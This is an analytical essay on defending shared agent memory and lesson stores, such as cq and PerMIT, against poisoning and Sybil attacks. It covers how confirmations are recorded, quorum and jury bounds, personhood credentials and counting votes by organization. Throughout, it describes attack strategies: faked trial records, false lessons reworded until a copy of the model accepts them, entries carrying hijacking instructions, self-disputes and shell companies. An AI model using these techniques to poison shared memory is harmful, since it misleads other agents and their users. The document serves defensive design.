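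Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that drawing more answers does help in mathematics and programming, where software can check each answer and reject the bad ones. Trials give a lesson store such a check. If the errors in fifty trials had a correlation of 0.05, the trials would count as 14.5 independent voices, while fifty judgments with a correlation of 0.9 would count as 1.11. Both correlations are assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for trials of agents' lessons.

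Trials can also be weaker evidence than they appear. For example, an agent may follow the advice to check the body of Stripe's reply for an error, complete a payment, and report that the lesson worked, even though Stripe never refused a request and the lesson was never tested. Only an agent that received a 200 response with an error in the body has observed the fault. Harmless but useless advice could therefore collect thousands of honest confirmations.

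Fifty trials on one machine also provide little more evidence than one, since a faulty gateway there would affect them all. Copies of a model may also misread a result in the same way, for example by mistaking a cached reply for a new one.

### What would a store have to record?

*cq Skill*, the instructions that cq gives to agents, tells them to confirm a lesson "after verifying" it, so a confirmation is apparently meant to follow a trial. But confirmations carry no details, so the server cannot distinguish an agent that tested the lesson from one that found the text convincing. Mozilla.ai's page *Proposal* suggests that a lesson's record might include a contributor identifier, timestamps and a count of confirmations. These would help trace where the lesson came from, but would not show what each confirming agent did.

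A more useful record would belong to the individual confirmation:

| Information | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Trial or judgment | Keeps the two totals separate |
| The action taken and the reply received | Shows whether the agent met the condition that the lesson describes |
| How the agent decided that the lesson worked | Separates a passed test from an impression |
| Software versions, network route and time | Groups trials that took place in the same environment |
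| Model and instructions | Groups instances that are likely to err together |
| Account and organization | Groups instances with a common operator |

With this information, an operator could count fifty trials in one environment roughly as one observation, and fifty judgments by one model as little more than one opinion. The store could also show the details to a human reviewer, who would learn more from a list of five different environments than from a count of 847 agents. The drawback is reduced privacy, since a company may not want to publish its software versions and network routes.

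### Why an attacker can fake either kind

Faking a judgment only requires sending a confirmation. Faking a trial also requires a plausible record, but a language model can vary the software versions and error messages in that record as easily as it can vary the wording of a lesson.

The store could ask for proof that the trial took place. Stripe, for example, might attach a digital signature to its replies, which the store could check. This would stop invented replies, but it wouldn't show how many separate parties were behind the real ones. The seller of a rival payment service could recommend its own product, run a thousand instances that use it successfully, and submit a thousand truthful records. It could also run many trials and report only those with the result it wanted.

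Attackers can also exploit judgments without using false identities. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that honest reviewers may accept a poisoned entry even when a system limits how much weight an attacker's identities can supply. If many honest users run the same model, an attacker can rewrite a false lesson until a private copy of that model approves it. The same wording will then probably persuade many of the other copies, and their confirmations will come from real, honest users. The more alike the copies are, the better the attacker's private test predicts their responses.

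The effective-number formula cannot correct for dishonest records, because the operator must estimate *r* from information that the attacker supplies. Fifty instances that claim to run five models in fifty environments would look almost independent. To discount them safely, the operator has to group instances by something harder to fabricate than a line in a record, such as the user account they act under.

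## Should each user account count as one voice?

If a store counts each account as one voice, an attacker gains no extra voices by running more instances under the same account. The attacker would have to open more accounts, so the rule is only as effective as the barriers that stop one person from opening many.

PerMIT, the shared memory that Jiang and colleagues designed, counts this way. Its formula for the chance that a false entry gets promoted depends partly on how many identities the attacker controls. PerMIT's identities are "attested", meaning that an authority outside the system vouches for each one. The design assumes that this authority exists and does its job.

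### How PerMIT counts endorsements

Before an agent can use text from PerMIT's shared memory, a gate shows the user the exact text and the tool the agent would use it with, and the user accepts or rejects it. A language model can make this decision in the user's place. If the user accepts, PerMIT also records an endorsement that other users can rely on. In cq, by contrast, confirming a lesson is a separate step that an agent may forget or skip.

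PerMIT promotes an entry once N identities have endorsed it for the same tool and a fixed period has ended. Other users can then rely on the entry without approving it themselves. Only an identity's first recorded acceptance of a text counts toward promotion, even if someone resubmits the text months later. Without the waiting period, an attacker could send N endorsements in the first minute, before any honest user had seen the entry.

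Because endorsements count only for the exact text, an attacker can't collect them for harmless advice and then change a word. But a reworded lesson is a new entry, so an attacker whose first version fails can submit another. PerMIT limits how many entries each identity can submit in a given period. An attacker with more identities therefore gets more attempts as well as more endorsements.

### What happens when somebody objects

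A single rejection during the waiting period freezes the entry's promotion, and PerMIT refers the dispute to a panel of jurors. The rejection doesn't delete the entry, because one attacker could then remove any true lesson. The jurors are the next eligible users who want to use the entry, and they vote without meeting, each accepting or rejecting it at their own gate. To be eligible, a juror must have no recorded decision on the same text, and the attesting authority must have given the juror's identity enough weight.

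In the experiments, a panel had up to 31 jurors. Twenty acceptances cleared an entry, and twelve rejections removed it. These thresholds add up to 32, so a full panel of 31 always reaches exactly one of them. A cleared entry still needs N endorsements for promotion, but the jurors' acceptances can count toward that number.

The panel has no deadline, which is reasonable for a widely used lesson. But a true lesson about an obscure interface could stay frozen because 20 new users never arrive, and PerMIT eventually retires entries with no demand. In the meantime, users can still accept the frozen entry for themselves.

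Attackers may prefer to use their identities to file objections. PerMIT caps the number of unresolved objections per identity and lets each identity open only one dispute about an entry in each period. If panels keep overturning an identity's objections, that identity temporarily loses the right to object.

### The bound on false promotions

For each attempt to promote a false entry, the chance of success is at most:

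(1 − q)^(N − f) + P(at least m − s of k − s honest jurors accept)

Here *q* is the chance that an honest user who sees the entry rejects it, and *f* is the number of identities the attacker controls. The panel has *k* seats and needs *m* acceptances to clear an entry, and the attacker's identities can take *s* of the seats. (Jiang and colleagues allow *q* to differ between ordinary users and jurors, but one value is enough to explain the formula.)

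The first term covers the ordinary route, in which nobody objects. The attacker supplies *f* of the endorsements, so the other N − f must come from honest users who missed the problem. A single honest user who notices it will freeze the entry, so the attacker needs N − f misses in a row. The table shows this term when honest users catch half of the false entries they see.

| Attacker's identities | Quorum of 10 | Quorum of 20 |
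|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.0008% |
| 9 | 50% | 0.05% |
| 10 | No protection | 0.1% |
| 19 | No protection | 50% |

Each extra identity doubles the risk until the attacker has enough identities to meet the quorum alone. Even then, an honest user might see the entry during the waiting period and freeze it, though perhaps nobody will if hardly anyone uses the lesson.

The operator has to set *q* for the least careful honest users an attacker can reach, not for the average user, because attackers can choose whom to target. The value also has to hold after other users have accepted the entry, which is doubtful if all the users run copies of one model. If a text gets past the model every time, *q* is zero and no quorum size gives any protection.

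### Why the panel needs its own limit

The second term does not contain N, so a higher quorum does not protect the panel. An attacker can even send its own entry to the panel by objecting to it. The next table shows the chance that the experimental panel clears a false entry if each honest juror has a 60% chance of rejecting it.

| Attacker's seats | Honest acceptances needed | Chance of clearing a false entry |
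|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 of 30 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 14 of 25 | 7.8% |
| 11 | 9 of 20 | 40% |
| 20 | None | 100% |

With twelve seats, an attacker could also remove any disputed true lesson with no honest votes. PerMIT therefore requires the attacker's seats to stay below both the acceptance and rejection thresholds, which means at most eleven seats here. Jurors need extra weight, which is meant to keep *s* well below *f*, but this works only if the attesting authority is harder to fool about trusted identities than about ordinary ones.

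The panel's reliability also depends heavily on how careful the jurors are. If they catch 50% of false entries instead of 60%, an attacker with one seat can clear a false entry up to 10% of the time. That is much higher than the 0.8% in the first table for an attacker with three identities facing a quorum of ten. But if jurors accept a true lesson 90% of the time, a panel with one attacker on it wrongly removes the lesson in fewer than one dispute in 10,000.

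### What the simulations found

Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion promotion attempts, mostly to check whether attackers could get around the formula. The attacker had two identities, one of which could sit on panels, and faced a quorum of ten. With *q* at 0.6, the formula limits each attempt to a 0.9% chance of success. They tried nine attack strategies, including self-disputes, and none succeeded more often than the formula allows.

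An attacker who stopped showing the entry to honest users once it had enough endorsements succeeded about 43 times as often as one who always showed it to twelve. Stopping early meant that only eight users had to miss the problem, rather than all twelve. A simulated version without disputes did badly for a related reason. As more honest users saw a false entry, its promotion became almost certain, because the attacker needed only eight careless people among thousands.

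Another simulation covered a community of 120 users who shared 122 entries, two of them false. Sharing endorsements saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%, compared with checking everything alone. Raising the quorum from 3 to 14 cut the bound on false promotions 58-fold and required only 0.64 more approvals per user.

The 58-fold improvement partly reflects a very weak starting point. With two attackers and a quorum of three, one careless honest user completes the quorum. At the detection rate behind the 58-fold figure, the bound falls from about 61% to about 1%. It can't fall much further, because the panel alone contributes 0.8%.

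These figures apply to a single attempt. An attacker who submitted 100 differently worded versions of a lesson, each with a 0.9% chance of promotion, could expect almost one to be promoted. The simulated reviewers had fixed detection rates, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show how often real reviewers would notice a false lesson.

### What the live runs tested

In the live runs, communities of 12, 24, 60 or 90 language-model agents worked on simulated customer-support problems for a telecoms company, wrote down what they learned, and reviewed one another's entries. The researchers did one run at each size with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, using a quorum of ten.

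They then submitted 12 entries containing instructions meant to hijack any agent that read them, and PerMIT promoted none. This is encouraging, but with only 12 attempts, the true success rate of such attacks could be as high as about 22%. The entries were also fairly easy to catch. Jiang and colleagues expect that showing reviewers the exact text helps them spot hijacking instructions but not false claims, such as wrong advice about Stripe's status codes.

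More importantly for Sybil attacks, the researchers describe no colluding endorsers in the live runs. They submitted the false entries through the normal channel and left the honest agents to judge them. An entry therefore needed ten mistaken endorsements from honest agents, whereas an attacker with nine accounts would have needed only one. The runs test whether models can recognize hijacking instructions, but they don't measure how many identities an attacker might bring. All the reviewers in a run also came from the same model family, so their mistakes were probably correlated.

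In these runs, the quorum may have held back useful advice. In the largest Claude community, the promoted entries raised the average score on new tasks from 0.65 to 0.80, but agents that received every shared entry, promoted or not, scored 0.88. This was not a controlled comparison, since those agents had 71 entries to read instead of 48. The smallest community, with only 12 agents, could freeze an entry but could never supply the 20 acceptances needed to clear it.

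### How quickly can the attacker's identities grow?

The identity budget *f* includes every identity the attacker has ever controlled, because old endorsements remain in the record. Suppose an attacker starts with 20 accounts and replaces five each month. After a year its *f* is 80, even though it never has more than 20 accounts at a time. An operator who discovers a stolen account can lower *f* by cancelling that account's endorsements.

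As a community grows, an attacker will probably acquire more identities. The operator can respond by raising the quorum of endorsements each lesson needs, but then honest users have more to review. Jiang and colleagues identify when the risk and the work per user can both fall. They assume that a community of M users needs about M^β different entries, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, for example, a community that grows 100-fold needs only ten times as many entries.

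The total work of reviewing grows at least as fast as the quorum multiplied by the number of entries, and the quorum has to stay above *f*. The share per user is therefore at least about:

f × M^β / M = f / M^(1 − β)

This falls only if *f* grows more slowly than M^(1 − β). If β is 0.5 and the community grows 100-fold, the attacker's identities must grow less than about tenfold. An attacker who always holds 1% of accounts breaks this condition. In a community of a million, that is 10,000 identities, and no useful lesson will collect more than 10,000 endorsements.

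In the paper's example, *f* grows as the natural logarithm of M, and the quorum is twice *f*. For a million users, this gives an attacker about 14 identities over the system's lifetime and a quorum of about 28. At the American price for a phone check, 14 accounts cost less than $4.

PerMIT cannot enforce such a limit itself. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their shared-memory results hold only for a total that the operator can certify.

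### Could phone checks provide the limit?

A phone check needs no new institution, takes most honest users no more than a minute, and will deter less motivated attackers. But it limits the number of identities an attacker can create only by the price of phone numbers, which is usually low. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Personhood credentials* that phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys are too easy to obtain in quantity to show that two holders are different people. Phone numbers also make it easier for companies to track someone across services.

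Stricter versions also have problems. A paid subscription excludes people with low incomes, while an attacker with a profitable scheme can pay for it. A service that asks for a selfie with a driving licence collects much more personal information than it needs. Attackers can also generate the selfie with AI tools or buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

### How would personhood credentials work?

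A personhood credential is a digital certificate that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody be able to trace what the person does with it.

To enrol, a person shows the issuer that they are real and have not enrolled before. Part of this happens offline, for example in person or with a physical document, so an attacker can't automate all of it. The issuer could be a private body, or a government that offers one credential to each holder of a tax number. The person keeps the credential on their own device.

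When a person joins a lesson store, their device sends a *zero-knowledge proof* that they hold a valid credential and have not already used it to join this store. The proof reveals nothing else. The store identifies the person by a pseudonym that works only there. It can refuse a second registration and keep out someone it has banned, but it can't match the pseudonym to one at another service, even if it shares all its records with the issuer.

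This is almost exactly what PerMIT's formula requires. An attacker would need ten people's credentials to get ten voices, and ten phone numbers would not help.

People may hesitate to contribute if they fear that someone could trace their confirmations back to them. Adler and colleagues answer that the pseudonyms prevent this by design, as long as the cryptography is sound and the issuer stores little about each person. They also argue that the alternative may be worse, because services that can't handle fake users may start to demand legal identities. Users still have to trust these assurances, and most cannot check the cryptography.

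Some people can't get a credential because they lack the necessary documents or live far from an enrolment office. An issuer could also refuse people it dislikes or issue credentials to people who don't exist. The proposed remedy is to have several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust. But the limit is one credential per person from each issuer. If a store accepts five issuers, each person may be able to register five times, which would give an attacker five times as many accounts. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this, but that issuer could again exclude real people or invent fake ones.

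The rule limits how many credentials a person receives, but those credentials can later be sold or stolen. An attacker could pay 41 people for theirs. Adler and colleagues would make credentials expire or require holders to prove themselves again from time to time. This works well against theft, because the thief can't pass the new check, but less well against sale, because a willing seller can pass it for the buyer. PerMIT's budget covers the attacker's whole history, so even a credential held for one day counts.

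Credential expiry could also accidentally give one person extra voices. If renewal produced a new pseudonym, the store would count the holder as a new contributor, and the same person could endorse the same lesson every year. The issuer has to preserve the old pseudonym without making the person traceable.

A store can reduce the burden on honest users by asking for a credential only when they confirm or object to a lesson. Anybody could still read lessons and propose new ones. A developer who wanted only the advice about Stripe would never need to enrol, but the store might struggle to find enough people willing to confirm that advice.

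### Can an agent carry proof of the person behind it?

A lesson store deals with agents, but a personhood credential certifies that its holder is a person, so something has to link the two. World, a project that scans people's irises to give each person a single credential, offers tools for linking agents to a verified person. With such a link, someone could authorize any number of agents, and a store could trace them all to that person and count them as one voice.

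*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such systems for their users, describes iris-based verification that uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep people anonymous. An iris is hard to duplicate, and the check doesn't depend on government records. But people can't replace their irises if the data leaks, and some will refuse to be scanned. Adler and colleagues stress that personhood credentials don't have to use biometrics. Scanning also doesn't prevent someone from enrolling honestly and then authorizing a stranger's agents for a fee.

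Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, propose a more elaborate link to make someone answerable for what an agent does. They argue that this has to be a person or an organization, since an AI system has no legal standing. An ordinary access key proves only that somebody holds it, not who is operating the agent or which program the agent is running.

Their system has three parts:

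1. The agent stores biometric data about its owner and checks that the person operating it is the owner.
2. The owner passes an identity check and registers on a public blockchain, then registers each agent under that entry.
3. When another party asks, the agent supplies a cryptographic proof that it is running the program its owner registered, together with a credential that states what the owner has authorized it to do.

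A lesson store could count the owners' entries and ignore the number of agents under each. It could also hold an owner responsible for a false lesson, which may deter attackers who have a business to lose. Personhood credentials lack this advantage because their holders remain anonymous.

However, an identity check can establish that a registered owner is real and answerable without establishing that the owner has no other registration. To limit each person to one registration, all identity-check providers would have to compare their records, or the blockchain would have to accept only one provider.

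The proof of the program has a similar limit. It prevents someone from substituting different code, but an attacker can register a program written from the start to recommend a rival payment service, and every proof would then be valid.

Lin and colleagues protect the owner's personal details with zero-knowledge proofs, but anyone can look up which agents belong to the same entry. This makes it easy for a store to group them, but a company might not want competitors to see how many agents it runs and what they can do.

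### What does an account hide?

Even with a reliable limit on accounts, one account would not be equivalent to one independent observer. The table compares what a store would count in several cases with the information it would ideally have.

| Who is behind the confirmations | Accounts counted | What the count hides |
|---|---|---|
| One developer whose fifty agents tested the lesson in fifty different environments | 1 | Up to fifty useful observations |
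| Twelve colleagues who share one login and work on different projects | 1 | Several people's experience |
| One person with 41 phone-checked accounts | 41 | A single controller |
| 41 strangers who rented out their credentials | 41 | A single buyer |

The store counts too few voices in the first two cases, which delays true lessons, and too many in the last two, which can promote false ones. Better identity checks help only with the third case.

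The store can count one voice toward promotion and still show reviewers the fifty environments, which would recover some of what it loses in the first case. If the developer had invented the environments, the only damage would come from their influence on the reviewer.

### Should there be a limit on everything one account does?

PerMIT gives each identity one endorsement per text, but an attacker can reuse the same 41 accounts on every lesson in the store. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in them, is a precedent for a broader cap. It requires that adding or removing one person's data change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection.

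Some versions of differential privacy protect only a single record, such as one message, while *user-level* differential privacy protects everything a user has contributed. The analyst usually limits each user's total contribution, then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. The limit is meant to protect the user, but it also prevents any one user from having much effect on the result.

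A lesson store could use the cap without adding the noise. If each account could confirm only ten lessons a month, an attacker would need 8,200 accounts instead of 41 to give each of 2,000 lessons 41 false confirmations in one month. At the American price for a phone check, the cost would rise from about $11 to about $2,100. The cap would also stop an honest developer who had tested an eleventh lesson from confirming it, so the operator would have to set it with busy contributors in mind.

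Like PerMIT, differential privacy depends on honest identities. If one person holds *g* accounts, the guarantee weakens from e^ε to e^(gε). With ε at 0.1, one account can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.1, but 41 accounts can change it by a factor of about 60.

Checking individuals does not catch people who act together under instruction. Suppose a payment company asks 200 employees to confirm that its service is more reliable than Stripe. Each employee is a real person with one account and a valid credential, and some may even believe the claim. PerMIT's budget covers every identity the attacker controls, so if the company can tell its staff what to confirm, all 200 count toward *f*, even though an operator who looked only at the accounts would see 200 separate people.

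## Should each organization count as one voice?

If a store counted organizations, the payment company's 200 employees would together count as one voice. The operator wouldn't have to find out which of them had confirmed a lesson because they were told to, or how many agents each one ran.

Wilson leans toward counting each organization as one voice in the draft for cq. Each lesson's record includes the number of confirmations and the number of contributing organizations, the latter meant to help detect poisoning. Wilson suggests that 3 agents from 3 independent organizations might justify more confidence in a lesson than 800 agents from 2.

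cq's current scoring ignores organizations, so it would favour the 800. *Schema* allows optional fields in which an operator could store an organization count, but other cq software might not understand them.

### When are three agents worth more than 800?

The formula for the effective number of voices can test Wilson's suggestion. Suppose that two companies have 400 agents each, that the errors of any two agents in the same company have a correlation of *r*, and that the companies are independent of each other. Each company then counts as 400 / (1 + 399r) voices. The three agents from three companies count as three voices, so they are worth more when:

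800 / (1 + 399r) < 3

This is true when *r* is above about 0.67.

| Correlation within each company | Voices from 800 agents in two companies | Voices from three agents in three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 38.2 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 3 |

Adding agents would hardly change the threshold, because a company can never count as more than 1/*r* voices. How the agents are split between the companies matters more. If one company had 799 agents and the other had one, the threshold would fall to about 0.5.

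Correlations above 0.67 are plausible when copies of one model judge a lesson by reading it. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that copies of a small model answering hard questions were worth at most 1.1 to 1.2 voices, which corresponds to correlations between about 0.8 and 0.9, although their measure also counted agreement on right answers. Results from trials in many different environments could be much less correlated. At a correlation of 0.05, the 800 agents would be worth about thirteen times as much as the three. Wilson was therefore right to say "might", and whoever runs a store would need to know what the agents did before applying the rule.

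### What if the organizations share a model?

Unrelated organizations may still use the same model, so their agents may make similar errors. Let *s* be the correlation between the errors of agents in different organizations. The three agents count as 3 / (1 + 2s) voices, and the 800 as 800 / (1 + 399r + 400s). The three count for more than the 800 only if *r* is above about 0.67 + 0.33s, so the threshold rises as *s* increases.

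Suppose *r* is 0.9. If the organizations are independent, the three agents win by 3 voices to 2.2. If *s* is 0.39, the average correlation that Kohli found between different models judging pairs of sentences, they win by 1.68 to 1.55. If *s* is 0.8, which might be more realistic if every organization uses the same model, they lose by 1.15 to 1.18. Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for agents in different companies.

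Even a long list of organizations might add little. At a correlation of 0.39, one agent from each of the 312 organizations in Wilson's Stripe example would together count as about two and a half voices.

The two totals in that example also leave out how the agents were distributed across organizations. The 847 agents could include 536 from one company and one from each of 311 others. An organization with a single confirming agent may be a small honest firm, but it is also the easiest kind for an attacker to imitate. An operator would learn more from seeing how many confirmations came from each organization and which models produced them.

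### How does PerMIT limit each organization?

PerMIT, the shared memory from the previous section, allows an organization more than one voice but limits the total. It groups identities with a common origin into *identity pools* and caps the joint influence of each pool. The authority that vouches for each identity also assigns its pool. Jiang and colleagues list three kinds of fact the authority can use to do this: where the attestation came from, the organization, and the group of deployments the identity belongs to. An operator who wants one pool per organization has to set the system up that way.

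No language model may assign an identity to a pool or influence the assignment, and the assignment is permanent. Otherwise, an attacker might manipulate a model into treating ten accounts as ten companies, or move accounts between pools just before they endorsed a lesson. The drawback is that a developer who changes jobs stays in the old employer's pool. If the authority issued a new identity instead, the developer could endorse the same lesson twice.

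If promotion requires N endorsements from at least D pools, PerMIT counts at most N/D endorsements, rounded up, from each pool. With N = 10, as in the live runs, and an example value of D = 5, one organization can supply at most two endorsements. With D = 1 the store counts accounts, and with D = 10 each organization counts as one voice.

The next table shows how this affects an attacker with nine accounts in one organization. As before, honest users catch half of the false lessons they see, and the last column covers only the ordinary route to promotion, in which nobody objects.

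| Pools required | Most endorsements from one organization | Honest mistakes the attacker needs | Chance of getting them without an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.2% |

The published bound on false promotions does not include this improvement, because the attacker's nine identities might belong to nine different pools. If the quorum requires five pools, someone who controls two accounts in each of five organizations can meet it alone.

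PerMIT counts endorsements in the order they arrive. If two people at a company have already endorsed a lesson, a third colleague can still accept it for personal use, but their endorsement will never count toward promotion. This wastes some honest work, particularly if the third colleague tested the lesson more carefully than the first two.

The panels that settle disputes have a similar cap. With 31 seats and D = 5, each organization gets at most seven. One dishonest organization therefore can't cast the 12 rejections needed to remove a true lesson, but two could. The cap also means that if only two organizations use a lesson, the panel can collect at most 14 votes, which is enough to remove the lesson but short of the 20 acceptances needed to clear it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a dispute can stall when demand comes from few pools.

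### What does diversity not buy?

Jiang and colleagues warn that diversity "bounds correlation, not the minimum". An attacker can choose whom to show a false lesson, and can therefore avoid the average reviewer. A rule that requires several organizations only forces the attacker to find careless reviewers in more than one of them.

For example, suppose reviewers catch 80% of false lessons on average, but one careless team catches only 10%, and the most careless people elsewhere catch 40%. An attacker who got all ten endorsements from the careless team would succeed 35% of the time. If only two of that team's endorsements counted and the other eight came from the most careless people elsewhere, the attacker would succeed 1.4% of the time. That is much lower, but ten average reviewers would all miss the lesson only about once in ten million attempts.

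Organizations that use the same model may also miss the same false lesson. In the PerMIT simulations, correlated errors led to more false promotions and more wrongful removals. Jiang and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers from different models as well as different users, but pools based on employers don't guarantee a mix of models.

### Why count organizations at all?

Agents in one organization often share a source of error, such as a network gateway or an internal library. In cq's design they also share reviewers, so one mistaken approval can expose every agent in the company to a false lesson, which may then receive hundreds of confirmations.

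A real organization also costs more to create than an account, as long as the store checks that the organization exists. At the $100 each assumed earlier, the five organizations needed for a PerMIT quorum would cost $500, while ten American phone checks would cost $2.60.

The third argument is about responsibility. Wilson wants to hold the organizations that deploy agents, and the people within them, accountable, which may deter companies with a reputation to lose.

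However, the proposed contributor agreement says that contributors are not liable for what agents later do with their lessons. Wilson compares them to people who answer questions on Stack Overflow, and adds that a model interprets each lesson before acting on it, which weakens the link between the contributor and any harm. The agreement would probably encourage honest companies to take part. But it would leave the store with only milder penalties, such as a loss of reputation or reviewing rights, which won't worry a company that somebody has just set up to abuse the store.

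### Whose voices does the rule miscount?

Wilson's draft doesn't make clear how to count contributors who have no organization. If the store ignored them, it would lose independent developers' evidence. If it treated each one as an organization, an attacker could add an organization to the count just by opening an account. If it put them all in one pool, thousands of unrelated people would share two endorsements.

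The rule also gives a company with 50,000 engineers the same weight as a consultancy with one. The large company may have tested a lesson on dozens of separate systems built by teams that never speak to each other. PerMIT's cap helps little because it limits both to two endorsements.

Legal structure creates another imbalance. A business group with forty subsidiaries would have forty voices, while a rival of the same size that operates as one company would have one. An attacker could deliberately gain extra voices by setting up shell companies, which exist on paper but do no business. The store could group companies by owner, but an owner can register a company in the name of a friend or a paid representative. Grouping would also sometimes be wrong, because a recently acquired subsidiary may still have its own systems and staff.

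Several organizations may also be responsible for one agent. GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the foundation that oversees a global system of company identifiers, describes a case in which a developer creates the agent, a payment provider licenses it, and a business authorizes it to act on the business's behalf. If the provider runs the same agent for 500 shops, the lesson store could count one organization or 500. Counting only the provider would discard what the agent learned in different shops, but counting every shop would treat 500 copies of the same software as independent.

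A rule that several organizations must endorse a lesson is hardest to meet for obscure lessons. If the rule requires five and only three companies use an interface, they can't get a lesson about it accepted. An attacker with five shell companies could get a false one accepted, unless one of the three real users happened to see it and object.

### Pay to pollute

Vendors have a commercial reason to influence a lesson store. If contributors had to stake money on their lessons, a rich company could treat the losses as an advertising cost. Wilson calls this risk "Pay to Pollute".

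Suppose the stake is $1,000 and reviewers catch 90% of biased lessons. A vendor that expects $50,000 in sales from each biased lesson that gets past them would gain an average of $4,100 per attempt, after lost stakes. An unpaid volunteer who is right 95% of the time would lose an average of $50 per lesson. The stake would therefore discourage the volunteer more than the vendor.

Counting organizations would reduce the vendor's staff and agents to one voice. But the vendor could offer its resellers, business partners and customers a discount to confirm its lessons. These are real organizations with separate owners, so checking their legal status would not reveal the arrangement.

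Excluding vendors altogether would be a mistake, because they often know the most about their own products. Stripe, for example, is the best authority on which status code its servers return. cq's proposed warning about entities that contribute too much on one subject would probably flag Stripe for its lessons about Stripe, even if they were all correct. The store could publish such lessons with a label naming the vendor, but not count the vendor as an independent confirmation.

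Wilson's format has a separate category for lessons that recommend a tool. A vendor could use it to promote its own product, so an operator could require confirmations from more organizations for these lessons than for a warning about a status code. The draft also proposes using the counts for market research. For instance, if 50 agents in 12 organizations learn the same workaround, Mozilla.ai could infer that developers need a new tool. A vendor that could fake those 12 organizations could also fake demand for its product.

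### Why does this work for hospitals and banks?

Federated learning already has systems in which each client is an organization. Researchers call this *cross-silo* learning, as opposed to *cross-device* learning on phones and similar equipment. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe how the two usually differ:

| | Institutions | Devices |
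|---|---|---|
| Number of clients | 2 to 100 | Up to 10 billion |
| How the server knows a client | By its name or identifier | It does not use client identifiers |
| Participation | Can take part in every round | Usually once per training task |
| Availability | Almost always | Only some at any one time |

*Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) puts the number of institutions between two and a hundred, each of which is expected to stay for the whole training process. This makes it possible to keep the history of each client that FoolsGold needs, provided the system has client identifiers.

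In institutional systems, security comes largely from controlling who joins. According to *Federated learning in food research* (2024), these systems usually have a few carefully selected participants, which reduces the risk of a malicious one. A fake hospital would have to get past organizers who may know every real hospital in the project. Selected members can still cheat, though, and the credential check in Tertulino and colleagues' hospital experiment could not stop licensed members from doing so.

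A public lesson store that accepts any registered company would have institutions as contributors, but its membership would be almost as open as in the device setting. Its operators could not assume that these organizations were as trustworthy as the members of a hospital project. A group of sixty companies could instead run an invitation-only store and get most of the protection, but this would shut out newcomers and independent developers.

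Closed membership would help less with obscure lessons. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the server in an institutional system uses every client in every round, but in a lesson store with sixty honest members, only two may know a particular interface.

### How would a store verify an organization?

To check an organization, a store needs to know more than whether a company of that name exists. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) identifies three things that others need to establish about an agent: which organization stands behind it, who in that organization authorized it, and whether it acted within that authority. For example, an agent may have permission to buy supplies for a company but not to confirm lessons on its behalf.

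The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) gives each legal entity a unique code. Kech, who heads the foundation that oversees it, reports that regulators use it in more than 100 jurisdictions. The code would stop a company from registering twice under different spellings of its name. But subsidiaries with the same owner are separate legal entities and can each have their own code, so the LEI alone would not make them count as one voice.

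A digital version, the verifiable LEI (vLEI), also lets software check the identity and role of a person acting for a legal entity, and it became part of an international standard in 2024, according to GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)*. Without such a credential, checks across borders can be slow. Company documents that are valid in one of Hong Kong, Macau and mainland China often need checking again in another, according to Biometric Update's *AI generated fraud accelerates push for cryptographic organizational identity*. A store that relied on such documents would be harder for small foreign companies to join.

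The link from the company to its agents is less developed. In a discussion paper, GLEIF proposes "Agent Mandate Credentials", which would let an agent prove its identity, the authority it was given and its connection to a legal entity. No standards body has adopted the proposal. A competition entry called Agent-Anchor showed how a customer could check during a call that an agent belonged to the company it claimed to represent. Kech describes it as a prototype, and in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) he acknowledges that the infrastructure to prove quickly which organization is behind an agent is still missing. Kech's foundation would benefit from wider use of its identifiers, but his assessment fits the current state of lesson stores.

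Existing systems mostly don't record which organization a contributor belongs to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as GLEIF describes it, is designed to prove that a user authorized a payment and to leave a trail from the user's intention to the transaction. That helps settle purchase disputes, but it doesn't show whether two users belong to the same organization, which a lesson store would need. ERC-8004, the blockchain standard discussed earlier, accepts feedback from any blockchain address, which need not name a company. cq's hosted service identifies users by their GitHub or Google accounts, and *cq exchange* lists shared spaces for organizations as future work. Wilson's draft would have contributors prove which organization deployed an agent, but leaves open whether to use ordinary sign-in services or a decentralized system.

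GLEIF expects companies to create short-lived agents in groups, for small tasks, and to issue and cancel their credentials frequently. A third party that had to approve every credential might not keep up. Companies could issue the credentials themselves, but then they could create as many as they liked. A store would therefore have to trace each credential back to the legal entity and ignore how many that entity had issued.

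### What about a company's private store?

Inside one company's store, every lesson comes from the same organization, so counting organizations always gives one. Wilson imagines a financial technology company whose agents discover that an internal service needs a timeout of 15 seconds during batch processing, not the documented 5, and twelve agents across four teams confirm this. Counting organizations would give that lesson the same support as one that a single agent had confirmed by mistake.

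The company could count employees or teams instead. It already knows whom it employs and controls who gets an account, so an outsider can't register extra accounts. An attacker would have to steal accounts or work there. cq's draft allows separate sections of the store for departments, projects and teams, which the company could use to group confirmations.

A shared environment is also less of a problem in a private store, because many of the lessons are about that environment. For example, agents at the company whose faulty gateway turns every 429 from Stripe into a 200 are right to tell one another to check the response body, because all their requests pass through that gateway. Their lesson becomes false only when the company publishes it as a fact about Stripe.

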